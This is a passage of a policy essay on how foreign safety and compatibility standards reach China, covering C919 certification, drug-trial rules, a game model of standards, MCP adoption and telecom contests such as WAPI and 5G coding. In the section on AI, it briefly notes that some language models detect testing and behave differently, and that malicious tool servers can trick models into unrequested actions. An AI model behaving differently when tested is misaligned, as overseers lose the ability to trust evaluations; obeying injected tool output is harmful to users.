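European aviation regulators have more power over COMAC, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer, than the people who wrote the Euro standards ever had over a Chinese company. COMAC's C919 is meant to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. China's regulator certified the jet in 2022 under the country's rulebook for large airliners, as New Atlas' *Battery-only 19-seater puts China in the electric airliner race* notes. That rulebook closely follows the American one, so China had again adopted foreign safety rules on paper well before any foreign inspector looked at the product.

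The Chinese certificate was enough for the home market. COMAC had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, according to *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Selling abroad is harder. Most countries require their airlines to fly models approved by a major authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration, the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder reports, and leasing companies outside China say they want EASA's approval before they consider the plane. An executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company made the same point in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026). COMAC is willing to submit to European checks mainly because it wants to export the plane.

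The EU and China signed an aviation safety agreement in May 2019. It lets each regulator issue its own certificate without repeating all of the other's assessments, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an agreement* (2018). The treaty text, published by the Council of the EU, makes this depend on each side's continued confidence in how the other checks compliance. A Chinese certificate therefore saves COMAC some work in Europe but does not get the C919 approved there. COMAC had hoped for approval in 2025, but that April EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, said it would take another three to six years, so 2028 at the earliest.

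EASA pilots have been flying the C919 in Shanghai. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, reports that they deliberately stalled and spun the aircraft to gather data to compare with the certification requirements. Two unnamed sources said that by July 2026 the flights were nearly over and had revealed no major hardware risks, although approval was not imminent. European regulators also watched the first heavy maintenance checks on C919s in service, which should show how durable the aircraft is.

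An earlier report in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定*, describes software problems in how the crew interact with the C919. An unnamed source told the outlet that only small corrections were needed. If that is right, foreign inspectors found faults in an aircraft that already had a Chinese certificate and was carrying passengers. The faults were minor, but correcting them is the sort of change in practice that foreign AI standards would have to produce.

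COMAC also has ways around Western approval. It has placed its smaller C909 jet with airlines in Indonesia, Vietnam and Laos, where regulators accept Chinese certification, according to AviTrader (2025). In August 2026 Air China began flying the C919 between Beijing and Ulaanbaatar. COMAC also has enough customers at home, where the bottleneck was the supply of Western engines. A source quoted in Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* expected about 15 deliveries in 2026, against an original target of 28. COMAC could ignore EASA for now, but it keeps inviting the inspectors in, presumably because it wants foreign sales later and EASA's approval would be a mark of quality everywhere.

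### Medicines

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines on how companies should test medicines and report the results. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990 so that a company could use the same evidence in several countries. China's drug regulator joined in June 2017 and won a seat on the management committee a year later. A regulator that joins must already apply three basic guidelines, on the shelf life of medicines, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials. It then introduces others in stages. In 2020, China issued new rules for clinical trials that were closer to the ICH text than its old ones.

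Several groups in China wanted this. Patients were waiting years for medicines already on sale elsewhere, and the regulator had a large backlog of applications. Young Chinese biotechnology companies hoped to sell abroad. The committee seat also gave China a say in rules it had previously adopted from others, so recognition probably mattered more here than it did for diesel engines.

Failures to follow China's written rules for drug trials had become public before the country joined the ICH in 2017. In July 2015 the regulator told companies to recheck the trial data behind 1,622 pending applications and warned them that inspections would follow. Companies withdrew most of the applications. Some of these may have had incomplete records rather than invented data, but China had had rules on good clinical practice for more than a decade, and much of the industry evidently did not expect to pass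 an inspection against them. Because this crackdown came two years before China joined the ICH, any improvement in Chinese trials since 2017 may owe as much to the inspections as to membership.

Foreign regulators judge Chinese trial results for themselves. In February 2022 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 14 to 1 that sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly, needed further trials. Its main trial had taken place only in China, and the FDA doubted that the results applied to American patients. The agency then rejected the drug. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, a cancer drug from Junshi Biosciences in Shanghai, after pandemic travel restrictions had delayed the factory inspection. Chinese companies that want to sell in the United States must satisfy American reviewers, which gives them a reason to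 run better trials than the home market may require. This incentive is weaker for medicines they sell only in China.

### What carries over to AI

Chinese vehicles became cleaner mainly because their pollution harmed people in China, and that motive is weakest for the most severe AI risks. People in Beijing could see the smog, and most of the benefit of a cleaner truck went to people in China. Chinese officials have similar reasons to act when AI is used to defraud Chinese citizens, but less reason to worry about a model that helps somebody attack computers abroad. Losing control of a powerful model would threaten China as well, but nobody there has experienced that. A serious accident inside the country could change official attitudes quickly, as the smog of 2013 did. After that smog, the environment ministry still took about three years to get clear enforcement powers.

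AI developers have export interests too, but few customers insist on a safety certificate the way airlines and leasing companies do.

I am more hopeful about Chinese AI companies' wish for recognition. They want foreigners to trust their products, and some might accept outside testing to earn that trust. But EASA's approval is worth having because its pilots try hard to expose faults in the aircraft. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give AI companies some of the prestige without that kind of testing.

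AI safety also lacks a stable test. Regulators can test how an aircraft stalls, or count deaths in a drug trial, in the same way for decades, but new AI models can make a test obsolete within months. AI testing could also repeat the problem with the Beijing buses, whose engines passed an established test that didn't measure the right thing. Some language models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, much like a car with a defeat device, except that nobody has to build this behaviour in. A Chinese developer could therefore pass an imported safety test in good faith and still release a dangerous model.

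Physical products are also easier to control than AI models. Customs officers can stop a shipment of cars or pills, and an aviation authority can ground a plane, but they have no equivalent control over a model file that anyone can copy. COMAC also needs a regulator's approval for significant changes to the C919, while an AI company can alter the model behind its chatbot overnight.

The delay may be the biggest problem. China's car rules trailed Europe's by 5 to 10 years but were still useful, because engines change slowly and vehicles stay on the road for a long time. An AI safety standard that reached China five years late would cover models that hardly anyone still used. It would have to arrive much sooner, and someone in China would have to check whether it worked. With the car rules, Chinese scientists measured what the buses were really emitting, and a Chinese ministry eventually gained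 the power to act on such findings. European regulators could not have done either from a distance.

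## Why compatibility standards spread between rivals

Compatibility standards need no policing, because each user benefits when others use the same standard. Economists call this a network effect, and it doesn't depend on trust between the users' governments. But rivals that want a common standard can still fight over whose to adopt.

### A game with two stable outcomes

In this model, the West and China each choose between a Western and a Chinese standard. The table shows what each side gains, in illustrative units, where h is the value to China of going alone.

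| | China uses the Western standard | China uses the Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| **West uses the Western standard** | West 4, China 2 | West 1, China h |
| **West uses the Chinese standard** | West 1, China h | West 2, China 4 |

Suppose h is 1.5. If China expects the West to keep its own standard, China gets 2 by adopting that standard and 1.5 by refusing, so it adopts. Likewise, if the West were sure that China would never switch, the West would switch to get 2 instead of 1. Each side therefore wants to convince the other that it won't switch, and the usual way to do that is to start early and sign up so many users that switching looks hopeless.

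If h rises to 2.4, China does better with its own standard whatever the West does. If the West knows this, it should switch to China's standard, because it would then get 2 instead of 1. A country that doesn't need the foreign standard may therefore end up exporting its own. The market splits only if the West would also get more than 2 by keeping its own standard.

A large home market raises h. As a rough rule, suppose the Chinese standard's value to China is proportional to the share of potential users who adopt it, reaching 4 when everyone does. If China uses it alone, it is worth 0.8 when a fifth of potential users are Chinese and 2.4 when three-fifths are. Real network effects tend to fade as a network grows. A messaging service with a billion users gains little from the next hundred million, so China might pass the break-even value of 2 with well under half the world's users. Zhu, Sinkkonen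 and Mattlin argue in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that a government that endorses a standard at home gives it an edge in the international contest, especially if its market is as large as China's or America's.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that in communications, states mostly disagreed about which of several good outcomes to choose, and their relative power settled the matter. Most theorists of international cooperation had instead been asking how states escape outcomes that are bad for everyone. No state could stop radio interference alone, for example, so governments agreed on rules for sharing the spectrum, and the rules changed as national power shifted. In the game, both outcomes with a shared standard beat a split when h is 1.5, but switching standards takes 2 from one side and gives it to the other.

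Two players and two choices are obviously too few, as Mattli and Büthe (2003) admit about the similar game they use in *Setting International Standards*. But the simplification is less worrying given earlier work they cite by the political scientist Duncan Snidal, which shows that extra players harm cooperation much less in a coordination game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and can even help it.

### Patents and the price of adopting

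A patent is standard-essential when nobody can make a product that meets the standard without using the patented invention, so every maker of such a product needs a licence. Standards bodies usually ask patent holders to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but leave the price to negotiation and, if that fails, to the courts.

Suppose two ways of encoding a radio signal work equally well, and a standards committee picks the one that an American company has patented. A Chinese manufacturer that sells 100 million devices a year and pays $3 in royalties on each would then owe that company $300 million a year. The decision also leaves the patent holder without a competitor. A manufacturer that owns patents essential to the standard can use them to offset what it owes, which is one reason companies pay engineers to sit on these committees for years. Zhu and colleagues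 quote a saying popular with Chinese policymakers that the best companies set standards, the next best develop technology, and the rest sell products.

Royalties help explain why China gets only 2 from the Western standard. If patent holders charged China another 0.5, adopting the standard would be worth only 1.5 to China. With h, the value of going alone, at 1.7, China would refuse, and the West would lose an outcome worth 4 by seeking an extra 0.5. Concessions can make China more willing to adopt. If going alone were worth 2.5 to each side, each would keep its own standard. A Western concession worth 1 to China, such as cheaper licences, would give both sides 3 from sharing the Western standard.

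### Who gains from the rule-making process

Power alone does not explain whose preferred standard is adopted. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports a survey of companies in five manufacturing industries in the United States and four European countries, conducted in 2001 and 2002. Large majorities of both American and European firms expected more standards to come from international bodies. But 93% of the European firms thought international bodies should come first, compared with 52% of the American ones. The two economies were about equally powerful, so a theory based on power would have predicted similar answers.

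Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence on international standards depends on how its own standards bodies are organised. ISO and IEC committees try to accommodate each national body's technical objections, so a country does best if its companies hear about a proposal early and agree on a single position. European countries usually have one national standards body that passes information to companies and settles on a position. In the United States, hundreds of private bodies compete, and they treat news of international work as a benefit for paying members. American firms reported more often than European ones that the first draft of an international standard differed from what they already did.

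*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, their 2011 summary in The Regulatory Review, claims that influence in these bodies does not depend on a state's economic power. That is probably too strong for a contest between rivals, where a big economy can walk out and a small one can't. Among countries that keep participating, though, their argument suggests that China should do well, because it has one national standards system and the state can get companies to back a single position. This is an inference, because the survey included no Chinese firms.

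Neither ISO nor IEC produced the main compatibility standard for AI agents, however. An American company simply published one.

### How an American protocol reached Chinese agents

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools such as maps, databases and email, in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs a small program, called a server, that lists what the tool can do and what information it needs. An AI application reads the list and gives it to the model. To use the tool, the model produces a request in the agreed format. The application sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model.

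Without a common protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors. With one, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations. The protocol becomes more useful to application developers as more tools support it, and to tool owners as more applications do.

Chinese companies quickly adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a trend Chang and Hsiao reported in April 2025 in *Chinese tech giants embrace Anthropic's MCP to enhance AI integration*. KrASIA's *As AI agents multiply, is MCP the protocol to watch?* lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among the companies that announced support and launched their own MCP platforms. The map service Amap and the reading app WeRead opened official MCP servers.

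This went beyond announcements. Alibaba Cloud's customer documentation page *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains how to build a route-planning agent with Amap and how to collect web pages with Firecrawl, an American service. A Chinese cloud customer can therefore use an American tool through an American protocol. It is harder to tell how much customers use these connections. *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research has covered the protocol's design, with little evidence on its use inside companies.

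MCP was cheap to accept because Anthropic published it as open-source software and charges no royalty. Anthropic later gave up sole control by contributing MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI, a co-founder, says is meant to provide a neutral home for such standards. Alibaba joined the foundation in August 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). In October the foundation took on four more projects, with contributions from Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Chinese companies therefore pay nothing for the American protocol and have some say over the software around it, and both of these raise the payoff of 2 in the game.

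### China's alternative

Beijing has still built a fallback. On 26 June 2026 China's standards administration announced GB/Z 185-2026, seven documents on how AI agents connect to one another and to tools. GB/Z marks guidance, which is weaker than a recommended GB/T standard. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the aim was to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses would use agents.

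The seventh document covers tool use, as MCP does. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's commentary *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) acknowledges MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. It argues that neither has international consensus or fully meets the industry's needs. The Chinese series puts far more weight on identity. A registration service verifies each agent and gives it a unique code and credentials, which the service can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must confirm each other's identity before they interact. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reported that agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 codes by July.

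The codes may not stay voluntary. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a bulletin for European companies, says the administration plans to make the identity standards mandatory after trials. Foreign AI agents might then need a Chinese identifier to operate in China, and China would be the one using market access to spread a standard.

Chinese companies have not chosen between the two sets of protocols. Alibaba joined the American-hosted foundation seven weeks after the Chinese series came out. Huawei also belongs to the foundation, and it helped write the Chinese series and is testing it, according to Ma in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. Huawei has also released software for A2A-T, a telecoms protocol for communication between agents, according to Verdict. A third approach is to build on top of the American protocols. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu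 and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose lead author works for China Telecom, proposes a new gateway for finding agents and routing messages. It keeps A2A for links between agents and MCP for links to outside resources. The draft is on the website of the IETF (2026), a body that writes internet standards, but anyone may submit one and it has no official standing.

This hedging is practical in software because a tool owner can support two protocols with some extra programming, and a gateway can translate between them. A country can't easily fit two kinds of electrical socket in every wall. The game therefore oversimplifies the choice for AI agents by allowing only one standard. China can get most of the benefit of MCP while it develops its own protocol at home, which raises h for any later dispute.

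Washington also treats agent standards as a competition. In February 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, began an initiative on them. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes it as supporting American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols and research on agent security. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), presents the work as advancing "human flourishing and U.S. leadership", a pairing of shared benefit and national advantage that fits Krasner's account.

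### A partial split in chip software

The choice is harder with AI chips because the software is tied to the hardware. Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA since 2007 to run general calculations on its chips, and it became a de facto standard as researchers wrote more code for it. CUDA programs are built for Nvidia chips, so a company that changes supplier has to translate or rewrite that code and then make it run fast again. Huawei offers an equivalent, CANN, for its Ascend chips.

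American export controls have weakened CUDA's hold in China. Nvidia's software standard is worth less to a company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips, so the controls give Chinese developers a reason to switch. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN, its alternative to CUDA, open source. The next month DeepSeek released an experimental model with key pieces of code in both CUDA and TileLang, a programming language from Chinese researchers that can be used for different makers' chips. According to SESEC, China's standards administration is now preparing standards for deep learning compilers, the programs that turn a model's operations into instructions for a particular chip.

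Chinese and American AI software differs mainly in this lower layer, which produces the instructions for the chip. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, which came from Meta and now belongs to a foundation that Huawei joined in 2023. Huawei supplies an adapter that lets PyTorch programs run on its Ascend chips. Chinese and American researchers can therefore still read and reuse much of each other's code, even when the chip instructions are completely different. If Chinese chips become good enough for the Chinese market, the lower layers could diverge further without forcing developers to give up PyTorch.

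### What a shared protocol changes about safety

Chinese adoption of MCP easily meets the test of practice and probably the counterfactual test, since Chinese companies would have needed some protocol, but not necessarily this one. But it has done very little to change how safe their models are. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, where systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, where rules align. MCP provides technical interoperability. It standardizes the format of a model's requests to tools but does not require anyone to test whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

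Connecting a model to more tools can add risk, because a model that could only write text can now send messages and change files. A malicious server can return text that tricks the model into doing something its user never asked for. Guidance in the Australian Government Architecture advises agencies to be cautious about adopting such protocols early and to deal with the known security weaknesses first.

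A protocol can spread some safety features if the party at the other end can check for them and refuse to connect when they are missing. For example, a server can reject an application that fails to prove its identity. If most servers did this, a Chinese application would have to comply or lose access to those servers' tools, even if Beijing opposed the rule. The same mechanism could spread limits on what an agent may do, or requirements to keep records that both sides can inspect. But servers can't use it to check whether a developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities before release, because a request from an untested model looks the same as one from a tested model.

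The foundation could try to close that gap by having servers require a certificate from an outside tester. But the burden of earning the certificate would reduce China's gain from the shared protocol, just as a royalty does. With h at 1.5, China would accept a burden of up to 0.5 and abandon the protocol above that. GB/Z 185 makes leaving easier, and each Chinese company that supports it reduces the burden a foreign safety requirement can impose before China leaves.

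## Chinese and Western telecom standards in competition

Since 2003, Chinese officials and companies have backed their own compatibility standards against Western favourites in four well-known telecom contests. Two ended in defeat, one in an expensive detour, and one in a compromise that put Chinese-owned patents in every 5G phone.

### WAPI against Wi-Fi security

Early Wi-Fi was easy to break into because everyone on a network shared one key and the encryption was weak. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008), a history that draws on interviews with Chinese officials and engineers, traces China's response to June 2001, when the information industry ministry published a plan for drafting its own wireless standards. Two months later, the ministry formed a group of companies and research institutes to write a better scheme, which they called the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI). It kept Wi-Fi's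 radio technology but replaced the part that checks identities and encrypts traffic. Under WAPI, a laptop and an access point each send a digital certificate to a server, which verifies both before the two devices agree on keys.

Wi-Fi did have a security problem, and Gao considers WAPI stronger than the security in Wi-Fi products then on sale. But the IEEE, the US-based engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, was already working on its own fix, 802.11i. On 23 November 2003, an IEEE official wrote to Beijing and offered to build WAPI into 802.11i. Three days later, two Chinese agencies banned the production, import and sale of wireless network equipment without WAPI from 1 December. They then gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004 to comply.

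The government treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and shared it with only eleven Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign suppliers would have needed a manufacturing agreement with one of the eleven, often a competitor, and feared having to reveal their own designs. The chairman of the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China. In March 2004, three US cabinet members wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers, warning that the mandate set a dangerous precedent for using standards as a trade barrier. In April, Intel announced that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips.

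At a trade meeting on 21 April 2004, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of Chinese and foreign comments, and take part in international work on wireless encryption, according to the US trade representative's office (USTR). Gao reports that in return the United States promised to ease some controls on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy" status at the World Trade Organization.

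American pressure probably worked so quickly because China had no good alternative ready, so its value of going alone in the coordination game was close to zero. Only one Chinese company, Founder, had obtained certification for WAPI products by then. Ministry officials told Gao that the company's access points didn't work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to make. If the ban had taken effect in June, Chinese shops would have had almost no wireless equipment to sell.

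China then asked ISO and IEC to make WAPI an international standard, but American officials refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts due to attend a meeting in Florida in November 2004. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda and the Chinese delegation walked out. WAPI and 802.11i eventually went to separate, simultaneous ballots. The WAPI draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), gives the dates as 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006.

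Gao reports that WAPI received 8 of 30 votes (27%) and 802.11i received 24 of 31 (77%). A Chinese account published by CERNET, China's academic network, also gives 8 and 24 votes. The American trade magazine InformationWeek reported 22% and 86%, possibly because it counted only the participating members. WAPI lost heavily on either count, but 802.11i was closer to failing than the percentages suggest, because just over a quarter of all votes cast against a draft is enough to block it. If the seven countries that didn't support 802.11i all voted no, they made up 23% of the total, and one more country switching from yes to no would have blocked it.

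The countries that rejected WAPI objected mainly to its secrecy. IEEE 802 (2005), the committee responsible for Wi-Fi, complained that the cipher had been deliberately left out of the draft, so nobody could build a compatible product from the text alone. Others worried that a secret cipher might hide a back door. Chinese officials replied that the IEEE had lobbied improperly, and some voting members agreed that the lobbying had been intense. China published the cipher in January 2006, when the ballot was nearly over. ISO and IEC added the same cipher, by then called SM4, to an international encryption standard in 2021, which suggests that its Chinese origin was not the main obstacle.

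In December 2005, China told government buyers to prefer Chinese wireless technology. ISO and IEC published 802.11i in 2006 (ISO/IEC, 2006). The IEEE 802.11 Working Group records that China proposed WAPI to ISO and IEC again in October 2009, this time as an alternative to Wi-Fi's own security. WAPI still did not become part of the international Wi-Fi standard.

At home, Beijing found an easier way to require WAPI. Regulators had never approved a mobile phone that could use Wi-Fi, so foreign makers had to disable the feature for the Chinese market. *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), a paper the United States circulated at the World Trade Organization, says Chinese officials had now agreed to approve such phones, but only if they also supported WAPI. The officials admitted that no written rule required this. An article on the website of CNIPA, China's patent office,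 quotes a Motorola engineer as saying that adding WAPI took only a software update. Foreign companies that had refused to share chip designs in 2004 accepted the new requirement. The same article notes that WAPI was not widely used even in China.

The requirement did earn some money for the Xi'an company Iwncomm, which owns key WAPI patents. Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing High Court upholds China’s first-ever SEP injunction in Iwncomm v. Sony* reports damages of about 9 million yuan against Sony in 2018. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court upheld an award of 142.8 million yuan, about $21 million, against Apple. Christine Yiu, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, explains that the lower court had tripled an ordinary royalty of one yuan per device, partly because it blamed Apple for the failed negotiations. If phone makers paid one yuan on each of 300 million phones a year, Iwncomm would collect about $40 million,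 which is useful income for a small company but trivial for a national industry.

WAPI now exists mostly as an addition to Wi-Fi. *Guides to Wireless Local Area Network Product Engineering Implementation* (2025), from the WAPI industry alliance (WAPIA), explains how to combine it with 802.11be, the standard behind Wi-Fi 7. A draft from the China Electrotechnical Society on wireless security in the power industry covers 802.11 networks both with and without WAPI. China also still comments on the Wi-Fi standard it once opposed. Stanley (2022), who chaired the IEEE's Wi-Fi working group, circulated the group's replies to comments China had filed in an international ballot on the standard.

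### TD-SCDMA and the cost of a separate network

A phone can support both WAPI and ordinary Wi-Fi security with the same radio. But TD-SCDMA, China's standard for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, covered the radio link itself, so an operator had to build a network for it. TD-SCDMA switches rapidly between sending and receiving on one frequency, while its main foreign rivals, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, use a separate frequency for each. Sharing one frequency lets an operator give more time to downloads when customers need it. The state-owned company Datang developed TD-SCDMA with Siemens of Germany, and in 2000 the ITU accepted it as one of several 3G standards. WAPI never got such international approval, but even with it, TD-SCDMA attracted hardly any operators outside China.

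Lower royalties were a large part of TD-SCDMA's appeal. Internet News' *China's 3G Wireless Ambitions Delayed* quotes a 2002 forecast by the brokerage CLSA that the standard could save hundreds of millions of dollars in payments to American and European companies. In November 2002 the government announced an industrial alliance to develop the technology, which *3G in China*, a journal article, calls something of a surprise.

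Washington objected to favouritism here too. At the same 2004 meeting that ended the WAPI mandate, China said its operators would be free to choose their own 3G standard. It repeated the promise in 2006, according to *The U.S.-China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade (JCCT)*, and added that it would issue licences without favouring any standard. But Beijing issued no 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G service. It then gave each operator a different standard. *China Mobile Pays a Price for Being First*, a press article, says the government forced China Mobile, the largest operator, to use TD-SCDMA. RCR Wireless News' *RIP* reports that China Unicom received a licence for W-CDMA and China Telecom one for CDMA2000. American pressure probably achieved something, since foreign technology entered the market, but the operators were not free to choose.

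China Mobile had about two-thirds of China's mobile subscribers in 2011, but by November it had only 40% of the country's 118 million 3G subscribers, and many of those used fixed-line handsets that didn't consume data. Few foreign companies made phones for its 3G network, which used a standard found only in China. Apple didn't sell iPhones through China Mobile until January 2014, more than four years after China Unicom got them. Even so, China Mobile had about 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, which shows that a state can get a standard widely adopted when it controls the biggest operator.

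The Chinese technology may not fully explain the slow start. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body, found that China Mobile took 14 quarters to move a tenth of its 2G connections to 3G. But it also describes China Telecom, which used an established foreign standard, as slow.

The network was expensive and short-lived. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) cites a Nomura Securities estimate that building it would cost more than 188 billion yuan by the end of 2014. Phone promotions and marketing brought the total to about 200 billion yuan, or $32 billion. Any 3G network would have cost a great deal, so only part of this spending was due to the choice of a domestic standard. The royalty savings were small by comparison. Even $500 million a year for five years, a generous reading of CLSA's forecast, comes to $2.5 billion, or about 8% of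 the total. If TD-SCDMA added more than that to China Mobile's costs, the added costs outweighed the royalty savings.

Caixin's *China Mobile Said to Begin Closing Its 3G Base Stations* (2016) reported that by March 2016 several of China Mobile's provincial branches had begun to close base stations that supported only TD-SCDMA. The company had moved to a fourth-generation standard, TD-LTE, which also uses one frequency for both directions. GSMA Intelligence describes TD-LTE and its two-frequency counterpart as versions of essentially the same standard. Chip makers could support both at little extra cost, and operators in Japan and India built TD-LTE networks too. China had kept its preferred approach by making it part of a shared standard, and Chinese companies now had years of practice in building such networks. It is hard to tell how much that practice helped them later, because they were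 spending large sums on research anyway.

### The coding choice for 5G

Radio links corrupt some of the bits they carry, so transmitters use a channel code, which adds extra bits that let the receiver find and repair errors. For 5G, Qualcomm, Samsung and many other companies favoured low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960. The Chinese company Huawei backed polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Turkey invented and published in 2009. Huawei had spent years turning them into products and patents. Other companies wanted to keep the turbo codes of earlier mobile networks.

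A small example shows the idea behind polar codes. Suppose a channel loses half of all bits at random. To send two bits, a and b, the transmitter first sends a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and then sends b. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out a, so it fails 75% of the time. Once it has a, it can recover b from either transmission, so it fails only 25% of the time. Repeating this step across four transmissions gives failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. In a long enough block, nearly every position becomes either almost perfect or almost useless. The transmitter puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with values set in advance at both ends.

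This works well for short messages, but it is slow for large files because the receiver has to decode the bits one after another. An LDPC receiver can check many bits at once, which makes LDPC better suited to large files.

3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards bodies, including one from China, made the decision. Its member companies settle technical questions by consensus where they can. At a meeting in Lisbon in October 2016, they chose LDPC for long data blocks. Huawei and its allies then asked for polar codes for short data blocks. The next month, in Reno, Nevada, the companies chose LDPC for those too, but chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries brief instructions on when a phone should transmit and how it should decode the data that follows.

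The Chinese state promoted 5G research and organised trials, but it didn't make polar codes compulsory at home or threaten to keep rival equipment out. Chinese companies didn't vote as a bloc. Lenovo supported LDPC for long data blocks in Lisbon, then polar codes for short ones in Reno. When its votes became widely known in China in 2018, online critics accused the company of betraying its country, and its founder had to defend it publicly. Huawei said Lenovo had done nothing wrong. A Chinese company might find it harder to vote on technical merit after that.

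Polar codes and LDPC are now both in every 5G phone, inside and outside China. In 2021 Huawei announced that it would charge up to $2.50 per phone for its 5G patents, and it reported licensing income of $560 million for 2022. Only part of that income comes from polar codes, because Huawei owns patents on many other parts of 5G, including LDPC. The patents also help offset the licensing fees Huawei owes other companies. Huawei reached this position by offering a code that did one job well and accepting that a different code would be chosen for the other job.

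### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei made a much more ambitious proposal at the ITU, with support from China Mobile, China Unicom and the industry ministry. It asked the ITU to study a successor to the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules that get packets of data from one network to another. Each IP packet carries the addresses of its sender and destination, and routers pass it on as best they can without guaranteeing when it will arrive. Under Huawei's proposal, called New IP, addresses could vary in length and a packet could specify the service required, such as delivery within a few milliseconds. Huawei argued that remote surgery, holographic calls and automated factories would require such changes.

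Western governments and many internet engineers opposed Huawei's New IP proposal. They feared that the design would tie traffic more closely to users' identities and make it easier for states to cut people off. Huawei denied any such purpose. The published documents contained too little detail to show who was right, so the critics' judgment rested partly on their view of the proposal's sponsors. In March 2020 the IETF, the internet standards body, responded that it saw no evidence that the technical needs Huawei described required a new protocol. It also warned that parallel work at the ITU could split the internet into networks that don't connect properly.

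The ITU's technical groups didn't agree to take up New IP, and the proposal had effectively failed under that name by the end of 2020. Similar ideas came back under other labels, including "Future Vertical Communications Networks". New IP did not replace the existing Internet Protocol in China either. The government there was pushing operators towards IPv6, a version of the protocol that the IETF had written in the 1990s.

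Huawei needed far more cooperation for New IP than for polar codes, because a packet may cross a dozen networks and a delivery guarantee fails if one of them does not implement it. Huawei also took New IP to the ITU, whose members are governments, although the engineers who maintain the Internet Protocol work mainly in the IETF. It had state backing and an outline at the ITU, whereas it had promoted polar codes in 3GPP with tested products, many allies and a specific gap to fill.

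### Scoring the contests

| Contest | Whose specification prevailed abroad | Whose prevailed in China | What China gained in patents or bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI, 2003 onwards | IEEE's Wi-Fi security | IEEE's in use, with WAPI required in phones | Small royalties inside China, and American promises on exports and trade status in 2004 |
| TD-SCDMA, 2009–2014 | W-CDMA and CDMA2000 | Split between all three by government licence | Experience and a strong position in TD-LTE; no sign that royalty savings covered the cost |
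| 5G coding, 2016 | LDPC for data, polar for control | The same | Huawei patents that every 5G phone maker needs |
| New IP, 2019–2020 | The existing Internet Protocol | The existing Internet Protocol | Nothing visible |

China never got one of its own specifications adopted in full abroad. It did best when it contributed part of a common standard, as it did with TD-LTE and 5G. At home, compulsory adoption kept TD-SCDMA in use for a few years and put WAPI in phones, though most owners ignored it.

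It is harder to draw lessons from these cases because China's position changed over time. In 2004 China depended on American wireless chips, so a threat to stop shipments was alarming. By 2016 Huawei was one of the world's largest makers of network equipment, and excluding it from 5G would have hurt everyone. A threat that worked in 2004 might therefore fail today. But China's growing strength can't fully explain the outcomes, because New IP was the most recent of these efforts and achieved the least.

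The sample is also badly biased. People remember these contests because foreigners opposed the Chinese standards, and a Chinese proposal that passed quietly doesn't become a case study. The Chinese video-coding standard AVS, for example, is much less famous. Licensing it cost about one yuan per device, and it was used in Chinese digital television and later became the basis of an IEEE standard. China's record would look better if the sample included more cases like AVS, and worse if it included all the forgotten proposals that nobody used.

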